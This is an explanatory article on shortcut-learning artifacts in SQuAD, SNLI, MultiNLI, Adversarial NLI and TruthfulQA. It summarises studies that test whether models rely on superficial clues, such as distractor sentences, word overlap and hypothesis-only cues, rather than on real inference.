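Training BiDAF on passages with added misleading sentences helped, but only against sentences of the same kind. Its score on the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the start of the passage and used a new set of false answers, the retrained network scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid false answers such as "Jeff Dean".

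### SQuAD 2.0

The Stanford researchers then created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the passages did not answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued in *Know What You Don't Know* that the guaranteed answer was a root cause of the shortcut, because a program could choose the phrase most related to the question without checking that the passage supported it. In SQuAD 2.0, a program had to recognise unanswerable questions and abstain, which made the task more like NLI, since the program had to judge whether the passage entailed an answer.

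Crowdworkers wrote the new questions, which were meant to be unanswerable, while looking at the passage and some of its existing questions. Each new question had to mention something in the passage, and the passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The act is the plausible wrong answer. The researchers checked 100 of the new questions and found that 93 were unanswerable.

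The best system tested, DocQA with ELMo, scored 85.8 F1 on version 1.1 and 66.3 on version 2.0. People scored 91.2 and 89.5. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on version 2.0, because almost half of its test questions had no answer. When systems or people did answer an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the wrong answer that the worker had planted.

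Rajpurkar and colleagues also noted that systems trained on sentences like Jia and Liang's were no longer easily fooled by them. They used Jia and Liang's word-swapping rules to generate unanswerable questions automatically, then trained DocQA on them. DocQA scored 89.6 F1 on a development set of such questions and 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. This is consistent with BiDAF's failure on the modified sentences, since in both experiments training helped with distractors made by familiar rules. The questions workers wrote were more varied and remained difficult even for systems trained on tens of thousands of such questions.

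### Passing the human score

Systems soon scored higher than people on both versions. The dates and scores below come from the leaderboard that Stanford maintains.

| Version and measure | Human score | First system above it | Date | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, exact match | 82.30 | 82.65 (Microsoft) | 3 January 2018 | 90.62 |
| 1.1, F1 | 91.22 | 91.68 (Microsoft) | 26 September 2018 | 95.72 |
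| 2.0, exact match | 86.83 | 87.15 (HIT and iFLYTEK) | 20 March 2019 | 90.94 |
| 2.0, F1 | 89.45 | 89.47 (HIT and iFLYTEK) | 20 March 2019 | 93.21 |

The first of these results made headlines, including Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), about an Alibaba system that scored 82.44 on exact match. The system's F1 of 88.6 was still below the human score. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rejected the claim. It quoted the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who explained that the human score was meant to measure the quality of the dataset, not people's ability. One question was so vague that one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building", and this disagreement lowered the human score.

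Another reason the human score on version 1.1 was probably too low is that it rested on one worker's answer per question, as Rajpurkar and colleagues noted. For version 2.0, they took a majority vote among an average of 4.8 answers. Systems could also learn from more than 87,000 training examples how much of a phrase workers usually marked. This skill raises a system's exact match score but has little to do with understanding the passage. A wider review of language benchmarks, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), found no real evidence for or against the claim that programs had surpassed people.

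The highest scores on the leaderboard date from mid-2021. For version 2.0, the leaderboard lists only three submissions from 2022 and three from 2023. Codesota's *Question Answering*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, now describes SQuAD 2.0 as "saturated", meaning scores are too close to the ceiling to separate strong systems. Researchers still use the data for narrower purposes. For example, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), a university course project, used SQuAD together with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences.

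Researchers have also used the unanswerable questions to test whether chatbots admit that they cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models, including GPT-4o and o1, on 20 datasets, one of which was SQuAD 2.0. The models often gave definite answers where they should have abstained, and larger models were hardly better. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. These averages cover many kinds of question, from medical cases to false premises, so they do not show how well the models handled SQuAD 2.0. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

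## Whether models use the artifacts, and attempts to remove them

A dataset may contain a shortcut that a given model doesn't use. On most test pairs, a clue in the hypothesis and a real comparison of the two sentences lead to the same label, so ordinary accuracy can't show which one the model used. To find out, researchers need pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong label.

### Hypotheses that repeat the premise's words

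McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a test for a shortcut that uses both sentences. They suspected that models predicted entailment whenever the hypothesis repeated words from the premise. Their test set, HANS, covers three versions of this shortcut. The last two columns show the accuracy of BERT, trained on MultiNLI, on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and on pairs where it does not.

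| Assumption: a premise entails | Example where it fails | BERT, assumption right | BERT, assumption wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." does not entail "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." does not entail "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

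BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. When a HANS hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT answered "entailment" every time.

The sentences were not too hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97%, and 95 workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%. The workers were about equally accurate on both labels, while nearly all of BERT's mistakes were false entailments. MultiNLI's training set contains little evidence against the assumption, with 2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. However, these pairs make up about 0.6% of the training set, so the HANS scores do not measure how much of BERT's 84% came from this shortcut.

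McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on all six groups. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added pairs. When those pairs included passive premises only as non-entailments, BERT scored 0% on passive premises that did entail the hypothesis, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut of labeling passive premises as non-entailments.

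### Models that do read the premise

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argued that critics had dismissed NLI models too quickly. A model trained on complete examples may still learn to do the task properly, even if those examples contain many artifacts.

To test this, they chose SNLI pairs that a simple classifier had labelled correctly, which were the most likely to contain clues, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted its original premise, in which the girl walks an ox through a green field. The new premise puts her on an ox in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis an entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat the old label, which is now wrong.

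RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on ordinary SNLI data, chose the new label for about 73% of the 300 rewritten pairs, so it must have used the premise in most cases. But this was below its 91% accuracy on the normal SNLI test set, and it scored only 42% on the 50 pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The added details typical of neutral hypotheses may still have made these pairs look neutral. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might be ignoring the premise, but does not prove that they are.

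This result is compatible with the HANS findings, because a model can use the premise and still compare it badly with the hypothesis, for example by checking only for shared words.

Rewriting premises by hand limits the size of such a test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the right label is neutral. Among pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, they counted how often it changed its answer after the swap.

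Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer only 47–82% of the time. In the remaining cases, they kept a label that the new premise could not justify. Models trained on RTE, a smaller and older inference dataset, changed their answer 97–100% of the time. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 also scored about 98% or higher, so the problem depended heavily on the training data.

Adding mismatched pairs labelled neutral to the training data raised the score of one model, T5-large, from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stayed at 89.3%. The model may still have been using shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only checks for shared words would also pass this test, because randomly matched sentences share few words.

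Elazar and colleagues had to leave SNLI out because, when they checked 50 mismatched SNLI pairs by hand, "neutral" was the correct label for only 70%. Both sentences in an SNLI pair are assumed to describe the same photo, so two unrelated sentences that both mentioned "a man" often contradicted each other.

### Deleting easy examples and writing harder ones

Gururangan and colleagues explained why deleting the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right can fail to remove artifacts. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no", and 80 of them are contradictions. Deleting those 80 leaves "no" only in entailment and neutral pairs, so a model can now use the word to rule out contradiction.

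Deleting examples that contain these clues also removes useful material. The word "animal" is a clue to entailment partly because a dog is an animal, and a model needs examples of that relationship. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing the clues across labels.

Automatic filtering is a more careful form of deletion. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on numerical representations of the examples and repeatedly discards the examples whose labels they predict most easily. AFLite can remove only the patterns that those classifiers can detect.

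*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) changed the writing task. A worker on Mechanical Turk received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and saw a model's prediction. If the model predicted the assigned label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. A stock contradiction such as "The man is sleeping" would probably not have fooled the model, which had been trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and could have learned to associate such sentences with contradiction.

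In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field," follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

Nie and colleagues collected three rounds of data, with a stronger model to fool in each. The test sets contain only hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the human check. A RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses scored 72% and 62% on those datasets, but the clues it had learned didn't work on the three new test sets, where it scored 29–33%, no better than chance. When the training data included Adversarial NLI, however, hypothesis-only accuracy rose to 43–50%, so the new hypotheses also contained some clues to the label.

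Low scores on Adversarial NLI partly reflect how Nie and colleagues selected the test pairs. BERT scored 0% on the first round because that test set consists of pairs it had misclassified. Later models also did poorly, even though the pairs were not selected based on their mistakes. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 405B, and none exceeded 70% on the third round.

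### Deleting the nouns

Newer language models learn from web text that may include the benchmarks, so a model could do well by remembering the test pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to distinguish this memorisation from the use of shortcuts. They tested eight language models and several smaller networks on damaged sentences, such as sentences with every noun deleted. "The man is sleeping" becomes "The is sleeping", which no longer identifies who is asleep but keeps the word "sleeping", the clue to contradiction.

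They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (perturbed accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and 72.8% on pairs with the nouns removed. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so R is 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72. An R of 100 means the damage did not lower accuracy, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

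Damaged sentences also made models choose the same label more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one label to 87% of MultiNLI pairs without nouns, up from 52% of intact pairs. Where a model's scores for each label were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all pairs before choosing the highest-scoring label. This correction raised DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49.

| Model | MultiNLI, intact | MultiNLI, R without nouns | Adversarial NLI, intact | Adversarial NLI, R without nouns |
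|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every model that answered directly kept 36–72% of its advantage on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both. This result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general because it comes from one model, tested on 400 pairs per task without the correction for repeated answers.

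The gap between the datasets could have other causes, such as Adversarial NLI's longer passages or its writers' choice of hypotheses that were difficult for models. Memorisation does not seem to explain it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of two of the models, for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found text from 72% of the premises in the first round of Adversarial NLI, but from only 21% of those in MultiNLI. If familiarity protected a model against missing nouns, accuracy should have fallen less on Adversarial NLI. Accuracy also fell about as much on pairs whose premises appeared in the training data as on other pairs.

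A cleaner test used 368 new pairs based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote 168 hypotheses in the style of MultiNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known clues. The remaining 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. The table compares the two sets of model-written hypotheses, with ranges across the language models.

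| | MultiNLI style | Known clues avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| R without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs left | 42–59 | 62–74 |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style. The difference ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 25 for Qwen3.8-27B. Memorization cannot explain it, because the pairs were new. Within the MultiNLI-style set, accuracy also fell 11–28 points less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. Both results suggest that the models use shortcuts.

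The reversal in the last row is harder to interpret. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not" and "never", which are clues to contradiction but also part of the meaning, so a careful reader would also struggle without them. Of the contradictions in MultiNLI's style, 39% contained a negation, compared with none in the other set.

Most of the new pairs received a label from only one volunteer, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker. The researchers kept only pairs on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label, which probably made the set easier. The hypotheses written to avoid clues were also longer, so the two sets differ in more than their clues.

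Results on MultiNLI itself were mixed. When nouns were removed, Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models lost less accuracy on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the other pairs. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solvable pairs, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not explain the mixed results, and they could not rule out that the models available only through online services had memorised MultiNLI.

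Models can also perform well on damaged text by using facts they learned earlier. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models kept 64–89% of their advantage over chance without the evidence passage. The wording of the questions contained no useful clues, so the models had probably learned many of the answers beforehand.

The scores of 93–98% on intact pairs without the known clues are strong evidence that current models can do this kind of inference. The models may also use clues when a sentence is damaged, or even when it is intact. We cannot tell from a high MultiNLI score whether a model used inference or clues, because both lead to the right label on so many of the pairs.

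### The same fault in other datasets

Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not remove the artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4 and two other models rewrite part of SNLI. A classifier trained only on the crowdworkers' hypotheses scored 72% on other human-written hypotheses and 88% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's hypotheses contained many of the same clues, and more consistently than the human-written ones did.

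Automatically assembled data can have cruder faults. Fact-checking programs decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a model on data in which a fixed placeholder stood in for insufficient evidence. The model identified every insufficient case in a test that used the same placeholder, but none of 54 human-checked cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but inconclusive. The placeholder was deliberately extreme, but the result shows that a model can get a perfect score by learning the wrong distinction.

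TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, but its true and false answers differ in wording. The current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers: the number of negative words, whether the answer began with one, the rate of hedging words, word count, average word length and variety of vocabulary. Without seeing the questions, it classified 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words.

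Namjoo and colleagues caution that negation often suits a question about a misconception. "No" may be the natural truthful answer when a question assumes something false, so the pattern partly results from the subject. A model that has learned to prefer negative answers can still use the pattern as a shortcut, but the classifier's score does not show that language models choose their answers this way.

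Namjoo and colleagues also produced a version of TruthfulQA with about 40% fewer questions, keeping 476 of the 790 pairs and removing those that most reinforced the six patterns. The same features barely separated true from false answers in the remaining pairs, though a classifier that used other features might still separate them.
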